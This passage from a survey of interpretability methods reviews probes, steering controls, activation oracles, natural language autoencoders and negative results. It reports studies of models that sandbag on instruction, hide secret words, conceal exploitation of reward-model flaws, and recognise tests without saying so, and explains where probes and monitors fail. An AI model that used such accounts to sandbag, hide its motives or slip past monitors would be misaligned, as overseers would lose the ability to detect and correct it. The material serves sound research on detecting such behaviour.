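Almost any large enough change to an activation will affect the output, so researchers compare the probe's direction with random ones. For steering, a random vector of the same length is a reasonable control. For removal, a fair control has to change the activation by about as much as removing the probe's direction does. Removing a random direction barely changes the activation, because in a space of d dimensions the component along that direction is typically only about 1/√d of the activation's length, or 1.6% if d is 4,096. A probe direction that carries much of the activation's length will therefore usually have a larger effect when removed, whatever it represents.

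In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, removing 16 random features hardly changed the model's output distribution. Most features of a sparse autoencoder are zero on any given text, so removing random ones subtracts almost nothing, which weakens the comparison. The probe-only features are the more informative control.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, used stricter controls. They grouped features of Gemma-2-2B by concept, such as "Texas" or "Austin". On prompts like "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", they suppressed the features for one state and amplified those for another. The model named the new state's capital for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states. The same number of random features from the same layers succeeded for 0.7%. Features chosen without regard to their labels, but with as much estimated influence on the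 output, succeeded for 4.2%, so influence alone does not explain the result. The 72.8% is optimistic because Birardi and Paulo counted a pair as a success if any of several feature combinations and strengths worked, though they also searched over strengths for the controls. The success rate varied with the topic, from 77.8% for questions about the author of a book to 18.9% for questions about who painted a picture, where random features succeeded for 1.1%.

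The second control checks that the model keeps its general ability, because an intervention that garbles a model's output will also stop it from lying. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, every altered output was still "True" or "False", but this is a weak check, since an intervention that biased the model toward one of the two words would also pass. They also measured how much the whole next-token distribution changed, which is more sensitive. Measuring accuracy on unrelated tasks would be a better check than either.

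The third control is a behavior that should not change. Barez and colleagues turn this into a score:

specificity = |effect on the target behavior| / sum of |effects| on the target and the control behaviors

If steering changes the rate of lying by 0.30 and the rates of two control behaviors by 0.05 each, specificity is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. If all three rates change by 0.30, specificity is 0.30/0.90, or 0.33, and the direction has no special connection with lying.

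Sometimes the right control is to change the input. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) describes an intervention on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. A probe could read vertical position with 94% accuracy, but the model's answers were right only 59% of the time. The intervention raised that to 79%, but accuracy rose just as much when a blank gray image replaced the picture, so the improvement can't have come from the image.

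An intervention that has no effect needs controls too. Jayabahu steered the model from the ally-and-rival game along the direction of the probe that could read the secret bit for both roles, and found no consistent response. But the pushes were at most 8.6% of the typical length of an activation, which may have been too small. The model also told rivals the truth on 0% of trials before any steering, so the experiment could have detected only an increase. Pushing every trial in the same direction might also help on half of the trials and hurt on the others, so Jayabahu ran a version in which the sign of the push depended on the true bit. A monitor couldn't do this because it wouldn't have access to the true bit, but the design is right for testing whether the direction matters.

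### Evaluation awareness: good decoding, little steering

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) report a wide gap between decoding and steering in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It answered 58.6% correctly under normal instructions and 15.6% when a prompt told it to sandbag. They then steered it along evaluation-awareness directions and computed how much of the lost accuracy came back:

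recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6%) / (58.6% − 15.6%)

Recovery stayed below 5% at all four strengths tested (±0.5 and ±1.0), so accuracy rose by at most about two percentage points. By contrast, a sentence added to the prompt, suggesting that the model was in deployment, recovered 83% of the lost accuracy. The best probe separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.829. The probe used in later experiments, chosen because it generalized better, had an AUROC of 0.816.

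That sentence is a positive control for the behavior because it shows that the model could recover. It doesn't show that a push of this size at this layer could change anything, so the pushes along these directions may have been too weak. The prompt had also told the model to do badly. A model that fails because of an instruction may not need to represent the situation as a test, and then even a perfect evaluation-awareness direction would recover little. The result therefore shows that a good AUROC doesn't guarantee control over a related behavior, but it doesn't show that the model ignores whether it is being tested.

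Nguyen and colleagues also steered with features from a sparse autoencoder. The best feature recovered 25%, but an unrelated feature for Japanese emoticons recovered about 21%. Without that comparison, the 25% would have looked like evidence that the model's representation of deception or testing caused the recovery.

*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports more success with steering. Its probes for test awareness had accuracies of 92.7% to 95.4% in three reasoning models, and steering changed how aware of testing the models appeared. The steering was applied at layer 62 or 63, near the end of the network, where it had the strongest effect. Steering so close to the output might mostly change which words the model writes, and choosing the layer with the strongest effect makes steering look more effective than it typically is. But the positive result means that the failure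 in Llama can't be generalized to evaluation awareness as a whole.

### Dormant pathways

An intervention can also succeed through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. In a 2023 paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda described how this can happen when researchers swap activations along a single direction.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 when a property is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer uses it. The second is a dormant pathway, meaning that it is 0 on every normal text and so carries no information, but later layers would respond if it changed.

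Now swap along v = (0.71, 0.71), which mixes the two. For h_A = (1, 0) and h_B = (−1, 0), the products with v are 0.71 and −0.71. The difference is about 1.41, and multiplying it by v gives (1, 1), so

h_B′ = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

Swapping the whole activation would have produced (1, 0) and left the output unchanged. Here the second number has gone from 0 to 1 and the output has changed, so it looks as if the model uses the property along v.

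Swapping activations along a direction can mislead when the direction mixes a part that the next weight matrix ignores with a part that it reads. This is most likely when researchers search for the direction with the largest effect, because the search favors such mixtures. Makelov and colleagues reported examples from GPT-2. To check for the problem, they split the direction into its two parts and swapped along only the part that the matrix reads. In their main example, most of the effect disappeared.

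Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed the search method, replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations that everyone would accept. They argued that a model may spread a property it really uses over many dimensions, and later layers may ignore some of them, so a direction with an ignored part isn't evidence of a mistake. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions, but credited the examples with advancing the field.

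The reply doesn't dispute that a swap can work as it does in the two-number example, so the check is still worth running, even though failing it isn't conclusive. The mass-mean probe is safer in this respect than a direction found by search, because subtracting one average from the other cancels any number that is the same on all texts. Steering can still cause a similar problem if a large α pushes an ordinary dimension to values it never otherwise takes.

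### Comparing claims with their evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, examined how often papers about model internals use stronger language than their methods support. They borrowed three rungs of evidence from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. Association: the property is predictable from the activations.
2. Intervention: changing the activations changes the output, on average over some set of prompts.
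3. Counterfactual: on this particular prompt, the output would have been different if the activation had been different.

They placed both the method and the wording of each claim on this scale. Probing is on rung 1, and ablation, steering and patching are on rung 2. "Is decodable from" is rung 1 wording, "mediates" is rung 2, and "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" are rung 3. A claim has a gap if its wording is on a higher rung than its method.

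Of the 186 claims in 50 papers, 53.5% of those that could be scored had a gap (95% interval 44% to 63%). The gap was two rungs for 23 claims, as when a paper reports a probing result as "the model encodes X". Claims in abstracts were no worse than those elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues give the paper on the Gemini probes as an example of careful wording. It describes how well the probes work without saying what the model represents.

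The 53.5% is much less certain than its interval suggests, because a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the classifications. Human oversight was limited to tasks such as defining the rungs, reviewing five example papers and setting up a check of 43 claims against their sources. When seven models classified the same claims from a fixed prompt, the share with a gap ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. Opus 4.5, one of the seven, found a gap in 41.9% this time. Agreement on the rung of the wording was 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), below the minimum of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. All seven models chose the same rung for only about a third of the claims. Even full agreement would not have proved the models right, because they probably learned the field's usage from the same papers.

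The scale is also debatable. Many researchers use "encodes" to mean only "is decodable from", and the checklist in the same paper lists "X encodes Y" under association, although the annotators had to put it on rung 3. When Joshi and colleagues dropped the gaps that rested only on such conventions, the share fell to 47.0%. Researchers also disagree about "necessary". Barez and colleagues compute a necessity score from the average damage that an ablation does, while Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a counterfactual claim that an ordinary ablation cannot establish. The audit is good evidence that readers could often take a claim to be stronger than its method allows, but it doesn't reliably measure how often. Joshi and colleagues stress that it also doesn't show that the findings are wrong.

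### Two checklists

Barez and colleagues list six standards for probing studies. Joshi and colleagues offer a seven-item form for any claim about model internals.

| | Barez and colleagues | Joshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | – | State it exactly |
| Baseline | Control task with random labels | None required, but list the alternatives not ruled out |
| Probe | As simple as possible | – |
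| Layers | Report the trend, not only the best layer | – |
| Intervention | Required | Only if the wording of the claim needs it |
| Wording | Keep decodability and use apart | No higher than the method's rung |
| Robustness | Seeds and data splits | For example prompt templates, seeds and kinds of ablation |
| Scope | – | Say where the claim applies and where it stops |

The two lists differ most on interventions. A paper that claims only that truth is decodable can satisfy Joshi and colleagues' form with a probe alone, but not the other list. The form's rule seems better, because a detector doesn't need causal evidence, as the sleeper-agent probes show. But the form is too lenient about baselines. An author can fill in every item and only mention that the probe may have read text length, without testing whether it did. Neither list requires a random direction as a control for steering,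 or test data in a new format.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets a more demanding standard. A claim must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, meaning that researchers should be able to use it to predict which inputs the model will fail on. Neither checklist requires such predictions. For instance, a researcher who finds that a translation model's features for "doctor" and "male" overlap should predict errors on sentences about female doctors and then test for them.

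Lee and colleagues judge that none of four families of methods (sparse autoencoders, attention maps, probes, and models built around expert-defined concepts) currently meets all three criteria. They give probes a "maybe" for falsifiability and prediction and a clear yes for reproducibility. The reproducibility rating is generous, because they want a reproducible interpretation to hold outside the data it came from, and deception probes have often failed to do so.

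## Readouts that answer in sentences

A verbalizer is a language model that answers in sentences, so unlike a probe, it can take questions for which nobody has labeled data. But it is harder to tell whether a correct answer came from the activations.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built verbalizers meant to answer any question about a model's activations. Using an oracle takes four steps:

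1. Run the target model, the one under study, on a text and save its activations at one layer, for one token or many.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that names the layer, contains one placeholder per activation, and ends with a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. Run the oracle on that prompt and, after its second layer, add each saved activation to the residual stream at its placeholder.
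4. Run the remaining layers and let the oracle write its answer.

Activations from different layers can differ greatly in length, so the third step rescales them. If h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder and v the saved one, the new value is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. With h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0, 20), the result is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9).

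The oracle starts as a copy of the target. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned it on about a million examples of three kinds:

- predicting up to 20 tokens that come just before or after the activations (about 60% of the examples)
- yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a statement is true
- questions from the LatentQA data about the target's system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation

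They then tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to hide something. In the game Taboo, the target model gives hints for a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads internals. When the target followed an encoded instruction hidden in its prompt, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. The other two tasks were to identify the gender a model assumed its user had, and to work out what a model had been fine-tuned on from the change in its activations. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier methods for reading internals on all four tasks. On three, they matched or beat every method, including plain prompting. They had not been trained on activations from fine-tuned models.

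### Text inversion and the verbalizer's own knowledge

A verbalizer's correct answer has two rival explanations. The verbalizer may have recovered the text around the activation and answered from that, which is called text inversion. Activation oracles are heavily trained in this, since most of their training examples require them to produce neighboring tokens. Or the verbalizer may have answered from its own knowledge. It is a complete language model, so it can name the currency of the United States whatever the activation contains.

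A verbalizer might also infer something that the target did not. In a shorter account of the oracles, Anthropic gives the example of a target that has picked up several clues about a user without inferring that the user is Irish. An oracle could combine the clues itself, which is Hewitt and Liang's camera problem with a far more powerful probe.

| Control | What the answer can draw on | What a good score would mean |
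|---|---|---|
| Same verbalizer, no activation | The question and the verbalizer's own knowledge | The task doesn't require the activation |
| Text-only model with the target's prompt | The text and the model's own knowledge | The task doesn't require anything beyond the text |
| Task whose answer is absent from the text | The activation, or a guess | The activation holds more than the text, if guessing can't explain the score |

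### The privileged-information study

*Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) applied the text-only control to a benchmark from earlier work on verbalizers. The benchmark's six categories include countries' currencies, athletes' sports and products' makers. The table shows average accuracy when the same model served as both target and verbalizer.

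| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LatentQA verbalizer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Li and colleagues also showed that text inversion is feasible. They trained a copy of Llama to reconstruct the input text from its activations at layer 15, then gave the imperfect reconstructions to an ordinary Llama, whose accuracy across the six categories again averaged 0.64. The verbalizer's score on this benchmark is therefore no evidence of a deeper reading, though these results don't prove that it relied on the text.

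Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a dataset about fictional people, to test verbalizers on questions whose answers are absent from the text. It gives each person a country and five favorites, such as a food and a board game. They fine-tuned the target model on biographies and interviews of these people, then asked existing verbalizers about the target's activations. In the first version, the attributes suited the names, and the LatentQA verbalizer got 42% of the board games and 33% of the music genres right. When Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes among the people, those scores fell to 1% and 6%. The verbalizer's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so they had mostly been guesses based on the names. The verbalizer scored zero when both the names and the attributes were invented.

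The activations did contain some of the missing information. On a larger set of invented people, with up to ten possible values per attribute, a linear probe reached 25%, compared with 10% by chance. The verbalizers still scored zero, although Li and colleagues had first fine-tuned the LatentQA verbalizer on texts about the same fictional world. The comparison favors the probe, which had about 2,600 labeled examples from this target and only had to choose from a list, but it rules out the explanation that the activations held none of the information.

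Karvonen and colleagues built their own shuffled version to test activation oracles, with only a name in the target's prompt. For the open models, oracles answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% for copies without oracle training. The Claude Haiku 3.5 oracle reached 35%, but the amount of training made no clear difference to its accuracy. Text inversion can recover only the name, so the gain for the open models suggests that oracles can read something the target learned in fine-tuning. But the untrained copy is an imperfect control, because oracle training also teaches a model to give short, definite answers, which makes lucky guesses more likely. Running the trained oracle without an activation would show how much of the gain comes from such guesses.

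### Oracles on safety tasks

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) tested the released oracles for Qwen3 models on three tasks where text inversion can't help. They were at or near chance on all three:

- **Arithmetic:** the oracle had to predict the result of a calculation before the target wrote any of it. It gave the same handful of numbers regardless of the problem.
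- **Sycophancy:** a user's preference had changed the target's answer, and the target's written reasoning defended the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle couldn't reliably distinguish this from reasoning that no user had influenced.
- **Missing information:** the target worked on a logic puzzle that lacked a key fact. The oracle couldn't identify what the target was confused about.

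A failure of this kind can mean that the oracle misses the information or that the activations don't contain it. A probe that succeeds on the same activations, like the one in Li and colleagues' study, is the positive control that distinguishes the two.

The oracles did better at explaining why a reasoning model was about to abandon a line of thought. But edits to the target's earlier reasoning suggested that correct answers mostly repeated keywords from the nearby text. Tests on topics that are censored in Chinese models illustrated the other rival explanation. An oracle made from such a model has already learned about these topics in its own pretraining, and its answers came mostly from that knowledge.

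*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that about half of the free-text answers in its study were too generic to check.

The oracles did work in settings closer to their training. They could predict neighboring tokens and choose among plausible reasons for a change of course. They could also detect that someone was steering the target before its text showed any effect, which is the best evidence that they read more than text. The study describes the limitations as fixable and recommends that every evaluation of an oracle include a run without activations and tasks that control for text inversion.

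### Oracles that learn not to report a word

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on activations from the model under audit can make the oracle worse. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo, each with one of five secret words, and trained an oracle on each copy's activations. The table shows how often oracles recovered the word from copies that were trained only on the game and readily gave hints.

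| Oracle's training activations | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| Copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The oracle still had the information, since a linear probe on its own activations could identify the secret word far above chance. Undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 restored much of the probability it gave to the word, so the problem lay in how the information reached the output. A plausible reason is that the secret word left a trace in all the training activations but the training answers never required it, so ignoring the trace would not have hurt the oracle's performance in training.

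The text probably accounts for some of the 94%, since the target was writing hints in some of the tests. But the oracle trained on the original model still did well when the target wrote uninformative text. The blind spot was smaller for copies that had learned to refuse questions about the secret, and Bersia and Gaintseva tested only one base model. Still, if an oracle doesn't mention something, that is weak evidence that the target doesn't represent it.

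### AObench and better oracles

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, including Karvonen, replied in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) that the failure on sycophancy was largely due to thresholds. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question, which keeps accuracy near chance. On the team's own sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, but the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83. This explanation is convincing for yes-or-no questions, but it can't account for the results on the arithmetic task, where the oracle had to produce a number.

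The number of activations an oracle receives also affects its score. When asked to explain why a model was about to change course, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token's activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The higher score exceeded that of Qwen3-8B given the full text and no activations.

Bauer and colleagues released AObench, a set of 11 tasks meant to be hard to solve by text inversion. In one task, the oracle receives activations from identical tokens that followed different earlier text, and the test is whether its answers differ. Their improved recipe raised the overall score, adjusted for chance, from 0.244 to 0.435. The largest single step, to 0.310, came from replacing the LatentQA questions. To make the new ones, a language model split the target's written reasoning in two and wrote questions about the second part that the text of the first part doesn't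 easily answer. The other changes were to use several neighboring layers, train on text the target had written, and inject the activations more strongly. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal, but found the new oracles noticeably less vague.

They also recommend asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight samples agree. On Taboo, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. The filter kept 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of the answers it kept were correct. But the filter does not protect against a verbalizer that ignores the activation, because an oracle that gives the same number for every arithmetic problem would pass it every time.

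Bauer and colleagues found that oracles trained for specific tasks matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. Early in the project, they also trained a model on the same tasks with the preceding text in place of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They don't consider that run strong evidence. If the result were confirmed, an oracle would be no better than a text-only model as a monitor, but it could still show whether a particular activation contains some piece of information.

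### Natural language autoencoders

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, which are scarce for a model's unspoken thoughts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic that avoids this. A verbalizer turns one activation h into a description, and a second model, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training pushes both to make ĥ close to h. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

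FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation and E an average over texts. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the reconstructions miss by 0.15, FVE is 0.7.

Both models start as copies of the target. They first train on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, which brings FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that lead to better reconstructions, then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

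This objective does not require a description to be true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while explaining it wrongly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a consistent result from a similar system built by Chalnev. Its descriptions identified the correct activation among 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for one by paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French, and FVE dropped only slightly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) instead uses a reconstructor that was not trained jointly with the verbalizer, and evaluates each claim in a description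 separately.

Many claims in these descriptions are false. The descriptions mention quotations and names that the text doesn't contain, and training did not reduce the rate of such errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and that claims recurring across several tokens were more often true. They could check this only for claims about the text, not for claims about the model's reasoning.

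They therefore looked for independent support in several case studies on Claude Opus 4.6:

- **Training data:** an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned a Russian-speaking user long before the reply, which led the team to suspect faulty training examples. They later found prompts translated into English whose answers were still in the original language.
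- **Attribution graphs:** a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491. The descriptions suggested that it had already computed the answer. A separate method that traces the influence of sparse-autoencoder features agreed.
- **Steering:** the model was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The team changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered with the difference. The rhyme changed about half of the time.

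The training-data case is the strongest, because the descriptions led to a prediction that the team could check outside the model, which is the kind Lee and colleagues demand. The steering case is weaker, because it shows only that the reconstructor can turn the word "mouse" into a direction that affects the output. That might work even if the original description was a lucky guess.

The same two rival explanations apply to these descriptions. The descriptions sometimes quote the input verbatim, but they are limited to under 500 tokens, so they can't copy a longer text in full. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five of their quantitative tests. They use the tests only to compare autoencoders with one another.

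This matters most for their claim that the descriptions reveal unspoken evaluation awareness. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any description indicated a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. In ordinary coding sessions, they flagged 2 of 50. But the verbalizer is a copy of Opus 4.6, so it could recover part of a benchmark question and recognize the benchmark on its own. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the measured awareness, which would also happen if the verbalizer were inverting text. Steering is a better test because it leaves the prompt unchanged. Pushing the activations toward or away from "this is a test" moved the measure in the expected direction. This shows that the verbalizer can detect such a signal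 when someone adds it, but not that the unsteered model had one.

The verbalizer's own knowledge is harder to exclude in their audit of a Claude Haiku 3.5 variant. Researchers had trained this variant to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Auditing agents using the autoencoder could identify this motive without access to the training data. But the autoencoder started as a copy of the trained variant, so its weights already contained the secret. Autoencoders for a later layer didn't produce the telltale terms about reward models, which suggests that the activations mattered too. Whether the secret came from the weights or the activations matters little to an auditor who only wants to find it, but it is the main thing to establish for a claim about what one activation contains. A run without the activation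 would test this directly.

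## Negative results and analyses fixed in advance

Baselines and controls help readers judge published results, but they can't correct for unreported failed experiments or for analyses that a team tried and dropped before one worked.

### The arithmetic of unreported failures

Suppose researchers test 100 hypotheses about model internals, and 10 of them are true. Each test detects a true effect 80% of the time (a power of 0.8) and gives a false positive for 5% of false hypotheses. On average, 8 of the 10 true hypotheses and 4.5 of the 90 false ones will test positive. So 8 of 12.5 positive findings, or 64%, are true.

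Now suppose each team tries five independent analyses and reports a success if any is positive. A false hypothesis then passes with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, and a true one almost always passes.

| Analyses per team | True hypotheses confirmed | False hypotheses confirmed | Share of positive findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8.0 | 4.5 | 64% |
| Five, any success counts | 10.0 | 20.4 | 33% |

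The second row does not involve invented data. Analyses of the same data usually give correlated results, so the real figure would be between 33% and 64%. Readers cannot tell where in that range it falls if a paper describes only the successful analysis.

Unpublished failures also make positive results look more reliable than they are. Suppose two teams test each hypothesis, and each team runs one analysis. If both get a positive result, the hypothesis is true 97% of the time. If only one does, it is true 27% of the time. But if the other team doesn't publish its failure, readers see a single positive paper and would put the chance at 64%.

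### What a failed probe shows

When a probe doesn't find a property, the result supports a narrow statement: this readout, at this layer and token position and with this much data, did not find it. A null result becomes strong evidence only if the study would probably have found the property had it been there. It helps if the researcher reports

- a positive control, in which the same procedure finds something known to be present
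- the smallest effect that the study could reliably have detected
- results for several layers, positions and kinds of readout

The detectable effect depends partly on the size of the test set. With n positive and n negative examples, the AUROC of a probe that is guessing varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about

√((2n + 1) / (12n²))

With 50 examples of each kind, the AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.058 when the scores don't distinguish the two kinds. A two-sided test at the 5% level has a power of 0.8 for effects of about 2.8 standard deviations, so a study of this size would reliably detect an AUROC of 0.66 or more but could easily miss one of 0.60. With 500 of each, it would reliably detect an AUROC of about 0.55 or more.

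The formula does not account for the training set, which may also be too small for the probe to find the right direction. To check the whole procedure, a researcher can add an artificial signal of known strength to the activations and see whether a newly fitted probe recovers it.

### A positive control that failed

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes a null result that a positive control showed to be meaningless. The test was meant to determine whether the direction that separates refusing from complying lies among a model's directions for moral content. It measured what fraction of another direction's length lay inside the space spanned by three moral directions.

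At the token just before OLMo-3-7B-Instruct starts its reply, known moral directions, each held out in turn, scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for random directions with the same covariance as the activations. The test couldn't detect known moral directions at this token, so a low score for the refusal direction would not have been evidence that refusal is separate from moral content.

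The activations at this token vary along very few dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal components. If all d variances are equal, PR is d, and if one component has nearly all the variance, PR is close to 1. Here it was 14.7, compared with more than 40 at the tokens of the user's request. With 14.7 dimensions, a random direction has about √(3/14.7), or 0.45, of its length in any three-dimensional subspace. With 4,096 equal dimensions, the figure would be 0.03. Reblitz-Richardson describes the moral directions as scoring below random ones, but 0.45 is the typical random score, so they did about as well as random. The test is useless at this token in either case.

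Qwen2.5-7B had a different problem. One dimension held 59% of the variance, so nearly all the random directions pointed the same way, and their 95th percentile was 0.92. Hardly any direction could have exceeded that, so almost every test would have given a null result. The fix was to rescale every dimension to the same variance and repeat the test.

Reblitz-Richardson also warns against reading only layers that come after the model has computed its decision, which is one reason to report results from several layers. The evidence comes from a single research program with four models, and each failure appeared in only one or two of them.

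### A model built to have a known answer

A positive control for evaluation awareness is hard to find because nobody knows whether a model recognized a particular prompt as a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) made one in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. A model organism is a model trained to have a property that researchers want to study. Theirs, based on Qwen3.5-27B, adds § to its reply when it takes a prompt to be a test, but rarely mentions tests in its reasoning.

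Donnelly and colleagues first trained it on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that use § in this way. They then trained it on examples from which another model had removed any reasoning about tests or §.

To check the label, they changed the system prompt's description of the situation. When the prompt stated that this was not an evaluation, the model used § in less than 1% of replies on every dataset reported. When it stated that this was an evaluation, the rate on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, rose from 5% to 94%. With neither statement, the model used § in replies to 99.7% of MMLU's multiple-choice questions and 15% of real users' messages from WildChat.

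Donnelly and colleagues then tested ten linear probes, 22 readouts based on the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles. They built all of these on the original model and applied them to the organism's activations before it wrote §. The table shows the AUROC of the best readout of each kind just before the model began to reason, the position where all three worked best.

| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
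|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

None is reliable across the four datasets, and the numbers are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of many readouts. The scores for BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, mean little because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts § with an AUROC of 0.973.

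The organism makes it less likely that scores are low because the model never recognized the prompts as tests. But the label describes the finished reply, and the model may not have reached its judgment when the readouts were applied. Applying them at later positions didn't improve scores on most datasets. The most useful comparison would be a probe fitted to § itself, to check whether the information was already there at these tokens.

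Steering activations along one probe's direction raised the rate of § on HarmBench from 5% to 41%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 0.2%. But without steering, activations along the same direction did not predict which prompts the model would mark (median AUROC 0.485, where 0.5 is chance).

The § label can also be missing when the model recognizes a test. On two sets of tool-use tasks, § appeared in at most 6.3% of replies even when the prompt announced an evaluation.

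### Sparse autoencoders as classifiers

Some of the most thorough negative results concern sparse autoencoders. Researchers had put a lot of work into them but had no list of a model's true features to check them against. Two groups therefore tested whether autoencoders help with a task that can be scored objectively. They expected a probe built on a few meaningful features to learn fewer accidental cues than one built on thousands of raw activation values, and so do better on unfamiliar data.

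On March 26, 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They had trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from HarmBench with ordinary, harmless instructions from Alpaca. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, texts meant to get around a model's safety training. Some prompts looked harmful but were not, for example because they only asked how many words a text contained. The 3,850 out-of-distribution test examples came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and disguises absent from training.

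- An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the shifted data.
- The best single feature could not even fit the training set.
- Probes with about 20 features did well on held-out prompts like those in training, but distinctly worse on the shifted ones.
- Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.
- A linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on the shifted data, so the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

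The ordinary probe is the positive control here. Its success shows that the activations contained the information, so the failure lies with the autoencoder or the way the team used it. The autoencoder's features had revealed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting cues before the comparison, which favored the ordinary probe because it might otherwise have learned them.

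In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) covered far more tasks. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. Their five baselines on raw activations were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The autoencoder probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes.

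The study simulated a practitioner who chose a method from a set for each dataset by its validation score, not its test score. It then measured whether adding autoencoder probes to the set improved the average test AUROC. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUROC fell slightly.

They had expected the advantage to appear under harder conditions:

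- Scarce data: with between 2 and 1,024 training examples, adding autoencoder probes brought no meaningful gain.
- Unbalanced classes: they found no meaningful gain when positives made up between 5% and 95% of the examples.
- Wrong labels: with up to half of the training labels flipped, an autoencoder probe did no better on average than logistic regression.
- Shifted test data: on eight datasets, logistic regression generalized better overall.

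One feature shows how a probe of this kind can fail. It detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but its AUROC was 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the prompts into French, because it was a feature for the English words.

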